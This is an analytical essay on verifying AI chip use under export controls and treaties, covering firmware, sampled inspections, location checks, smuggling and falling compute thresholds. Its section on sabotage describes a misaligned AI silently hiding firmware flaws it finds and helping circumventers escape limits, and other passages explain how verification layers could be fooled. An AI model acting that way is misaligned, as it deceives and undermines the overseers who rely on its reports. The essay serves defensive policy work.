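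### Preparing for stronger AI

The builder can use newer AI too, even after it is too late to change the circuits. If the builder's AI finds a permanent flaw three months before open-weight models can, the verifier has three months to remove the affected chips from the approved list or send inspectors to the data centres that use them. So a builder should keep attacking its own chips for as long as they count as verified.

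Updatable firmware lets the builder repair most of the mechanism with the best AI available at the time, but the updates are only as trustworthy as the read-only code that checks them. That code should do as little as possible, because later AI can help repair any feature the builder moves out of it and into the firmware.

The previous section suggested making firmware pass two unrelated signature schemes. A designer could also prepare for a break in one of them by including a third that stays unused until the manufacturer retires the broken one. The switch has to be permanent, or a circumventer could turn the broken scheme back on. The manufacturer would also need to put a key for the spare scheme on each chip at the factory, because a new key received over the network after a break might be false.

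Replacing chips on a schedule limits how far AI can advance while each chip is in use. If chips counted as verified for only two years, task length would double fewer than 7 times on METR's trend, growing 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold. Using a $30,000 chip for two years instead of four raises its yearly cost from $7,500 to $15,000, so a company with 10,000 chips would pay an extra $75 million a year. It could recover some of that by selling the old chips for uses that don't need verification, provided someone kept track of where they went.

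Putting the verification hardware in a separate device and replacing only that would cost less. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data passing between AI chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Some versions could be fitted to chips already in use, and their designers could optimise them for security instead of speed. If such a device cost $2,000 per chip, replacing it every two years would cost $1,000 per chip a year. Installing it would require visits to the data centre, but inspectors could use the same visits to look for tampering.

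Baker and colleagues think both on-chip mechanisms and separate devices will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. Among separate devices, the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the AI chip. A tap would also have to identify forbidden work from the data it collected, and a circumventer's AI could help disguise that work.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction, limiting how much data can enter or leave each group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside world. That would be enough to answer users' questions but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. Better AI wouldn't let a circumventer send more data than the connection can carry. But it could help researchers devise training methods that need to send less data, so the verifier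 would have to review the limit regularly.

### Sabotage by the builder's AI

The discussion so far assumes that the builder's AI works as intended. Scher and Thiergart warn of sabotage by a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI could plausibly target a system that limits AI development, because the system could restrict it or its successors.

The AI might write a subtle flaw into the firmware, but it would be safer for the AI to find a flaw and not report it, because people would find that hard to distinguish from an honest failure. A builder can plant known flaws and count how many the AI reports. This would reveal an AI that hid a large share of them, but probably not one that hid very few. Suppose an honest AI reports 80 of 100 planted flaws, and a dishonest one hides a single type that makes up one in 100. The dishonest AI would report 79 or 80, which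 looks the same.

Independent reviewers help more. If a second AI misses 30% of the flaws the first one hides, and a third independently misses 30%, only 9% get past both reviewers. That calculation fails if the models share a blind spot or a goal, which is more likely if one developer made them all. Checked proofs are a better safeguard where they apply, because the checker doesn't depend on the AI's honesty.

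The best AI model available to a builder may come from a company that the mechanism is supposed to check, and that company could sabotage the mechanism by training the model to overlook certain flaws. Under a treaty, each government could also examine the design with its own AI. This would make a planted flaw harder to hide, although a government that found one might keep it secret and exploit it.

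The circumventer's AI could be disloyal too. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for later ones. A circumventer with an open-weight model could try to train the refusal away or choose another model. An AI whose goal was to escape limits on AI development would have a reason to help the circumventer and sabotage the builder.

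## How often must a circumventer succeed to escape detection?

In the examples so far, the circumventer has needed only one usable flaw to win. That standard is right for a mechanism meant to block forbidden work, because one working attack unblocks it, but it is too generous to the circumventer if the mechanism is meant to detect the work. An owner who secretly alters 1,000 chips has to keep all of them looking normal at every check for as long as the work lasts. The verifier needs to find one altered chip and show what happened to it.

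Suppose each check has a 1% chance of exposing the owner. The chance of getting through *n* independent checks is 0.99^*n*, which is 37% after 100 checks and less than 1% after 500. An attack that goes unnoticed 99% of the time would be excellent in ordinary hacking, but an owner who has to repeat it 500 times will almost certainly get caught.

### Blocking misuse and noticing it

Operating licences try to prevent misuse, while location checks and activity logs only reveal it. The Chip Security Act aims to reveal misuse. It doesn't require a kill switch, so a smuggled chip could keep working after failing a location check, and the check would matter only if somebody acted on the result. The bill as introduced would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

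A verifier who only needs to detect tampering, not prevent it, can use weaker hardware. A tamper-proof enclosure has to withstand an attack unattended, while a tamper-evident one only has to be hard to restore afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used metal seals with random scratches on the inside. Its staff photograph the scratches before fitting a seal and check them against the photograph when they retrieve it. Forging such a seal means reproducing a random pattern in metal, which is manual work that a language model can't do. AI could still help someone look for a way around the seal, so the builder needs to test the whole enclosure.

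Detection can come too late. An owner might finish training a forbidden model in three months and copy it elsewhere, and finding the altered chips in the fourth month wouldn't undo that. Detection also does little against a government that no longer minds getting caught. But an owner can't escape simply by turning inspectors away. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that refusal indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation.

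### The sampling formula

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large fleet, so they have to pick some at random. Let *N* be the number of chips, *m* the number the owner has altered, *k* the number of inspections, and *d* the chance that inspectors notice the alteration when they examine an altered chip. A randomly chosen chip is an altered one with probability *m*/*N*, so a single inspection exposes the owner with probability *dm*/*N*. All *k* inspections miss with probability (1 − *dm*/*N*)^*k*. The chance of detection is therefore about

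1 − (1 − *dm*/*N*)^*k*.

Suppose an owner has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 500 at random. If they notice 90% of the alterations on the chips they examine, they have a 98.9% chance of finding at least one. If the owner uses AI to conceal the alterations better and inspectors notice only 30%, that chance drops to 77.7%. Inspecting 1,500 chips instead would raise it back to 98.9%.

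| Chance of noticing an altered chip (*d*) | Detection with 500 inspections | Detection with 1,500 inspections | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98.9% | Over 99.9% | About 330 |
| 0.3 | 77.7% | 98.9% | About 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 39.4% | 77.7% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 13.9% | About 30,000 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Detection depends almost entirely on *d* multiplied by *k*, so the verifier can offset concealment that is three times as good by inspecting three times as often. At $1,000 per inspection, going from 500 inspections to 1,500 would cost an extra $1 million, on a fleet worth $3 billion at $30,000 a chip. The verifier needs a larger budget to do this, but not better AI. The size of the fleet hardly matters. If the owner has altered 1% of the chips, 500 inspections work as well on a fleet of a million as on one of 100,000.

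Sampling is poor at catching small violations. If the owner altered only 50 of the 100,000 chips, 500 inspections with *d* at 0.9 would have about a 20% chance of detecting at least one. A verifier concerned with training runs on thousands of chips can accept that.

Detection also takes time. If the verifier spreads 500 inspections over a year, it makes its first find after an average of 2.7 months when *d* is 0.9 and 8 months when *d* is 0.3. A forbidden project that lasts three months would face only 125 inspections. The verifier would catch the owner before the project ended 68% of the time when *d* is 0.9 and 31% when it is 0.3. Better concealment therefore lowers the chance of detection more when the project is short, and the verifier has to base its inspection rate on the shortest project worth stopping rather than on a full year.

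The formula assumes that the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will pick. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act lists "periodic" audits as one permitted mechanism but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might move the evidence before the auditors arrive. With enough warning, an owner can reduce *m* to zero for the day. To prevent this, inspectors could draw serial numbers at random on arrival and forbid anyone to move equipment until they finish.

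Chips that haven't been tampered with can also fail an inspection. If 1% of them look suspicious because of damage or a sloppy repair, 500 inspections produce about five false alarms, compared with 4.5 real finds at a *d* of 0.9. The verifier therefore needs a slower, more careful test for chips that fail the first one. Owners should also have to report repairs as they happen, so that a broken seal with no matching repair record is evidence of tampering.

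### When one disguise works on every chip

A more serious problem is that the inspections may not be independent. The owner will probably use the same disguise on all the altered chips, so if it fools the inspectors once, it may fool them every time.

Suppose the verifier thinks there is an even chance that the disguise is perfect and an even chance that inspectors would see through it 60% of the time. The average *d* is still 0.3, but 500 inspections now have a 47.5% chance of catching the owner instead of 77.7%, and more inspections can't raise that above 50%. More inspections of the same kind help if the disguise is fairly good, but the verifier needs a different kind to detect a perfect one. If the disguise also had an even chance of being perfect against a second method, independent of the first, the chance that it was perfect against both would be only 25%.

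Software checks are the most likely to have a *d* of zero. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a demonstration, done with Nvidia, of how someone who compromised the infrastructure under an AI model could affect the model and its reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. Eclypsium sells products meant to fill that gap, so it has an interest in stressing it, but Nvidia had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in systems built around its own chips. A verifier who read only the reports from those controls would be no more likely to detect such a compromise by reading them more often.

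A stolen master key can also bring *d* to zero across a fleet. A circumventer who steals the key that signs one chip's reports can impersonate only that chip, but if they steal the manufacturer's key for signing firmware, every chip that trusts the key will run their firmware, and nobody has to open an enclosure. One theft is then enough, as long as it stays secret. Designers can make the theft harder to hide. The read-only boot code could record a fingerprint of whatever firmware it loads, and the manufacturer could publish a list of every release it has signed. A chip that reported a fingerprint that matched none of them would reveal the theft. This protection would fail if the circumventer had also stolen the keys that sign the reports, and the verifier would then have to rely on evidence that doesn't involve signatures.

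Ansari describes a similar trade-off inside the chip. One guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of security blocks spread across the silicon, but it creates a single point of failure.

### CSET's comparison of location checks

Location checks are a practical case of the choice between watching every chip cheaply and examining a few closely. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published a study of them in October 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study covers in-person, mail-in and video inspection, inventory software, and three types of geolocation, which use GPS, the networks a chip connects to, and the time signals take to travel between the chip and trusted servers.

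Feldgoise and his colleagues required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate the cost of each of the two methods and the number of diverted chips it would find. In-person inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any scenario.

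The sampling formula suggests why, since sending another signal costs almost nothing once the servers are running. The verifier can therefore check every chip every day, while inspectors have to travel. But Feldgoise says signal-delay checks have serious limitations, and CSET concludes that the best approach would probably add a few physical inspections. Feldgoise considers inspections particularly useful for following up leads.

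Inspections also find diverted chips that signal-delay checks miss. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 chips out of 100,000. They don't disguise 800 of them, and the signal-delay checks expose those. For the other 200, they copy the keys and leave devices in the approved building that use them to respond in the chips' place. Signal-delay checks will never find those 200, but an inspector who looks in the right slot will see that the chip is missing. With 500 inspections, the chance of finding at least one of the 200 is 63%. Finding one would matter much more than recovering a single chip, because it would prove that somebody had broken the mechanism.

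The security of the signal-delay check depends on which part of the chip signs the replies. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary by Mark Dalton, summarises CSET's assessment of three options. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Signing in dedicated hardware is the most secure but can't cover chips that companies have already installed. CSET recommends the middle option, signing in firmware, which Dalton calls the least bad choice rather than a good one. The recommended check therefore has the same weaknesses as firmware.

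Timing checks need the signature because ordinary network measurements are easy to manipulate. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that an attacker who combined false delays with falsely fast replies could appear to be within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen place. The signed random challenge prevents falsely fast replies as long as the key is still in the chip. GPS is more precise but easier to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

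Dalton also worries that the system would create new targets. A location service needs a network path into the protected part of the chip, and between 39 and 500 servers around the world to send the signals. Attackers might flood those servers with traffic or interfere with the signal delays, and smugglers might put chips in places where the location estimate is ambiguous. The network path is the most worrying target, because a flaw in it could expose honest customers' data. Flooding the servers would stop the verifier from receiving answers but wouldn't produce a false one, and a data centre whose chips repeatedly stopped responding would be a natural place to inspect.

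### Measuring from outside the chip

A treaty on AI development would have to establish what chips are computing as well as where they are. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others:

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's work | Chips may be insecure, and their suppliers untrustworthy |
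| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Nobody has solved how to identify the work from the data |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
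| Intelligence agencies | Secrets gathered without cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Two of these layers use equipment outside the chip, so they don't depend on the chip's firmware or keys. They work best together with repeated computation, in which the owner declares what work the chips did and keeps records of the inputs and intermediate results. The verifier reruns randomly chosen short stretches of the work on trusted machines and compares the results. If 1% of the declared record is false, rerunning 300 stretches will catch at least one false stretch 95% of the time. Here *d* should be close to 1, because a false result won't match the rerun. But repeated runs of the same program on AI chips can differ slightly, so the comparison has to allow for small differences without letting the owner hide larger ones.

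Reruns say nothing about work the owner never declared. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accordingly lists sampled reruns alongside measures to account for undeclared computation. Power sensors can help with that. The verifier estimates the total amount of computing from power use and checks that the declared work adds up to it. If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, the owner of 100,000 chips could still hide 5,000 chips' worth of work, so the precision of the estimate matters a great deal. (None of this covers chips that the owner never declared.)

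Harack and colleagues proposed a similar design in July 2025. Verification hardware in each data centre would collect the evidence, and a separate data centre that both sides had verified would analyse it without revealing either side's secrets. They think all verification tools are imperfect and verifiers will often need to combine tools that cover each other's weaknesses.

### The 2026 pilots

Engineers have begun to build parts of this, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps to record what passes between them. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed of H100 servers inside a research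 cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

Lucid's arrangement could provide *d*, the number that the sampling formula most needs. The attacking team could alter some chips and leave others alone, and inspectors could try to identify the altered ones in a blind test. If they found 30 out of 30, the verifier could be 95% confident that *d* was at least 0.90 for that kind of alteration. The result wouldn't apply to a disguise that the team hadn't thought of, so the team should have the best available AI, and the verifier should repeat the test whenever a better model comes out.

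Amodo's article describes work in progress and gives no results. The field is still small, although *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss repeated computation, physical sensors, confidential computing and related methods. That is twice IFP's count of people working on technical verification, but many attendees presumably work mainly on something else.

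### Reading evidence and faking it

AI can help the verifier read all this evidence. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But if such a classifier is wrong about 5% of both forbidden and innocent jobs, and 10 of 10,000 jobs are forbidden, it will flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 500 innocent ones. AI could sort through the 500 much faster than people could. However, Ansari found no systematic test against owners who disguise training as other work, which they can use AI to do.

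The verifier has some advantages. A fake has to agree with every independent record of the same event, so a false log must match the power readings, the network traffic and the reruns. Some of those records are physical, and AI can't make a working chip use no power, though an owner can waste electricity to make the chips look busier. The owner also lacks feedback on whether a fake is convincing. That advantage shrinks if a treaty lets both sides study the equipment, since the owner could then practice on a copy. Harack and colleagues list transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices, which would let the owner inspect the machine without learning what it will check.

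Time also favours the verifier, because a forged record stays the same while AI improves. An attacker gains in the same way from a chip's unchanging circuits, but an owner who forges a log in 2027 has to fool the AI of 2027 and, if the verifier keeps the log, the AI of 2030. The risk of later discovery would deter some owners from cheating, but less so if the forbidden model would be obsolete by then or if nobody would still punish them.

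AI helps the circumventer more against the layers that depend on people. The laser attack on 10,000 chips estimated earlier would need 160 staff. If each had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of them reported it that year. If AI and automation let 20 people do the same work, that chance would fall to 18%. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so governments could start them soon, but they may become less reliable as AI replaces the people who might have reported a project.

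### One trick against several layers

If three layers each catch a violation 70% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. This calculation applies only when all three cover the same violation, since adding sensors to a data centre doesn't help detect a route that avoids it. If there is a 10% chance that the circumventer's AI has found one trick that defeats all three layers, the chance of escape rises to 12.4%, and adding more similar layers can't bring it below 10%.

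A secret gain in efficiency could be such a trick. Suppose an owner declares that a job needs 10,000 chips but has AI-written software that does it with 8,000. Reruns match the declared results because the results are genuine, and the power readings look normal because the other 2,000 chips are busy with forbidden work. Baker and colleagues list a version of this problem among their open challenges, since the verifier has to know how efficiently the chips could have done the declared work.

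The verifier can also use AI to make the same software more efficient. If it finds a version that needs 8,200 chips, the owner has to explain what the other 1,800 were doing, and only 200 chips' worth of work can stay hidden. Two sides with similar AI would tend to find similar improvements, so here equal help favours the verifier. A frontier developer with a much better private model could hide more work. The network taps might still reveal hidden training, because training on 2,000 chips requires them to exchange a lot of data, and more efficient software doesn't eliminate that traffic.

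Layers are most valuable when they fail for different reasons. Two sensors from one supplier, read by the same AI model, may share a weakness, while a power meter and a whistleblower probably don't. The verifier should also avoid sending all the evidence through one trusted cluster, since a flaw there could corrupt the results of every technical layer at once.

If a trick did defeat the technical layers, the verifier could fall back on a cruder rule that data centres must shut down. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that the technical tools aren't ready and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean such a shutdown. Inspectors and satellites would check that the data centres stayed shut, and the tools would later let them reopen. A large data centre uses a lot of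 power and gives off a lot of heat when it is running, so AI would do little to help its owner pass it off as idle. But a shutdown also stops all the permitted work, and governments would be reluctant to order one each time somebody's AI found a new trick.

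## Can AI help a circumventer avoid the checked chips?

Shutting down every declared data centre would not affect undeclared chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling, weak enforcement and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If so, verification might still fail even if its builders won every contest described so far. But this supports the symmetry argument only if avoidance becomes easier because circumventers use AI.

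### Smuggled chips

Avoidance already happens on a large scale. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar number. Because many of the chips were newer models, Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power was equal to that of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

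Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100s' worth of chips went missing or were on their way to China. Epoch AI lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it, assuming investigators had noticed about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells. The results were 530,000 and 700,000 H100s' worth. The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is wide partly because investigators could have noticed anywhere from 10% to 80% of the trade. CNAS (2025) had estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a similarly wide range.

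The methods in the court cases don't require AI. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes companies that appeared legitimate, shipments through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 servers and called a senior Nvidia manager its "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company's owner in a much larger case.

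AI could speed up the paperwork in such schemes, but it can't move servers across a border or persuade a supplier's employee to risk prison. Office costs are small compared with the profits. One alleged deal on Epoch AI's list involved about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million in China. If AI had saved the smugglers $1 million in office work, their margin would have risen from about $53 million to $54 million.

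AI may well help investigators more than circumventers. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, but it also leaves records. The American export-control agency already uses trade data, licence applications and tips from industry, and AI could compare far more of these records than its staff have time to read. A front company would then have to keep its claims consistent across all of them.

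If new chips came with location checks, a smuggler would also have to defeat the checks or accept that the verifier would notice the chips were missing. Most chips already in China shipped before any such requirement existed, so they will stay outside the system until they wear out or become too slow to matter.

### Chips outside the rules

A rule has to define which chips it covers. American export controls have defined them by total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets them for data centres, and officials have already had to revise those criteria. Scher and Thiergart caution that frontier AI may not always need specialised hardware. If developers learned to train large models on thousands of pooled gaming cards, a verifier might have to monitor consumer computers, which would seriously intrude on privacy. Cryptocurrency miners have pooled hardware this way, but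 Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt at the scale AI needs.

Exemptions can leave gaps too. A treaty might exempt chips that are good at running models but bad at training them. Those chips would have to stay bad at training even after researchers developed new methods for training on them, which Scher and Thiergart think may be impossible to guarantee. A treaty might also exempt small data centres. But if methods for training across distant sites keep improving, a developer could split a run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart think a state intent on cheating could easily afford to pay 30% more to train this way.

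AI can help a circumventer use hardware that is hard to use, because much of the difficulty is in the software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two obstacles to relying on Chinese chips. China lacks the equipment to make enough of them cheaply, and their software is unstable, buggy and poorly documented. AI agents that write and debug code could reduce the software problem fairly quickly, but they can't do the same for the equipment shortage.

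Scher and Thiergart's concern that superintelligent AI could invent a new way to make chips would also apply to monitoring factories. Fewer than 20 plants now make the chips that matter, so a verifier can watch them all. A process that needed none of today's specialised machines could move production to places the verifier doesn't know about. Somebody would still have to build the new plants, though, and a leading power would probably have such an AI before a smuggler did.

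### A sixfold gain each year

The circumventer may also need fewer chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put models on a single scale of capability *C* and related it to the number of training operations *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

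Here *k* is the gain from extra computing and *b* is the quality of the training methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. They then found that *b* had risen by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

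At that rate, a training run that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 / 6^2, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The next table shows how long the run would take on a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s, assuming each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time on 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 19 months |
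| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 64 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 16 days |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 6 hours |

The threefold figure is an older estimate that Scher and Thiergart used. The top and bottom rows are the ends of Ho and colleagues' range, which is wide because they estimated *k* from only three families of models. They also assumed that better methods help small and large runs equally. But Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little or even hurt at small scales and help more in larger runs. A hidden project with few chips would then gain less than the table suggests.

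Large training runs are already less essential than regulators assumed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. A rule that covered only runs above 10^26 operations would have missed those models even if every chip's report had been accurate.

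In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 for one of them and thought matching it with this year's better methods would still take about 10^26. If dangerous abilities appear only in models of that class, a hidden project still needs a lot of chips, at least for now.

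### A hidden project with 1% of the computing

Better methods help everyone, so a developer with more chips should still have the better model. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a hidden project that uses the leader's methods but 1% of its computing is behind by roughly 0.77 points of capability (0.168 × ln 100). The best models improve by about 0.55 points a year, so this is a lag of about 17 months. That may be enough if the verifier's aim is to stop a cheater from overtaking everyone else.

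The performance effect is much less reassuring if a treaty requires the leader to stop. The hidden project would still gain about 0.3 points a year from better methods alone and reach the leader's frozen level in about 2.6 years. It also doesn't help if the worry is a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, because that ability is just as dangerous in a model that is 17 months behind.

### Lower thresholds

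Regulators can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had supported 10^26 as a starting point for Californian law but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). He added that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently.

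A lower threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. But because algorithms are improving, a threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year to keep catching the same capability. One compromise, recommended by *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is to use the threshold as a filter. Exceeding it would trigger a notification and a closer look at the model, and heavier duties would apply only to models that turn out to be risky.

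Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to oversee thousands of chips running for months, and excluded smaller uses to protect privacy. A thousand H100s running for three months perform about 3 × 10^24 operations. Two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains would shrink today's 10^26-operation run to about that size, the smallest the scheme could be expected to detect. To catch smaller runs, the verifier would have to monitor universities and ordinary companies.

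### Looking for hidden sites

AI can help search for undeclared data centres by analysing satellite images, electricity records and construction permits. This should work well for very large sites, but small ones leave little evidence. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, and the industry uses most of its electricity for work other than AI. A better image classifier can't show what the computers in an ordinary-looking building are doing.

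The problem also gets harder each year. New chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, so the power needed to train a given model falls nearly tenfold a year (6 × 1.6) for someone who can get them.

For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than look for buildings. AI suits this job because tracking involves matching production, shipping and registration records. But the tracking has to be very accurate. If factories had made 10 million chips and the verifier could account for 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough to fill two hidden sites of 5,000 chips each.

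### General progress or the circumventer's own AI

Even without AI to help with research, the circumventer could copy methods that other developers published or failed to keep secret. Two years of progress elsewhere would then shrink the 10^26 run to 2.8 × 10^24. Efficient training is therefore a serious threat to chip verification, but it is poor support for the symmetry argument because the threat would exist even if people did all the research without AI.

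AI does make that research faster. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that AI speeds up engineering at a leading developer by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If better methods arrived 1.2 times as fast, the two-year gain would be 6^2.4, or 74-fold instead of 36-fold, and the run would need 1.4 × 10^24 operations. The effect may be growing, since AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But METR found that much of the evidence on acceleration inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. The speedup helps AI developers in general, and circumventers benefit only when the results spread.

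A frontier developer that cheats, by contrast, can use its own AI to find a more efficient method and keep it secret. The verifier would then overestimate how many chips a forbidden run needs, much as outsiders overestimated the computing behind Claude. Here the circumventer's AI does weaken verification, and the builder's AI can offset that only by finding the same method.

How many circumventers end up in that position depends partly on what a treaty says about publishing research. Under Plan A, a proposed agreement that the LessWrong users were discussing, developers would have to share their algorithmic advances. The rationale is that the verifier watches every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, hidden projects would benefit from each advance too. If developers kept the methods secret, a hidden project would have to rediscover them, probably with AI, and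 use some of its few chips for the experiments.
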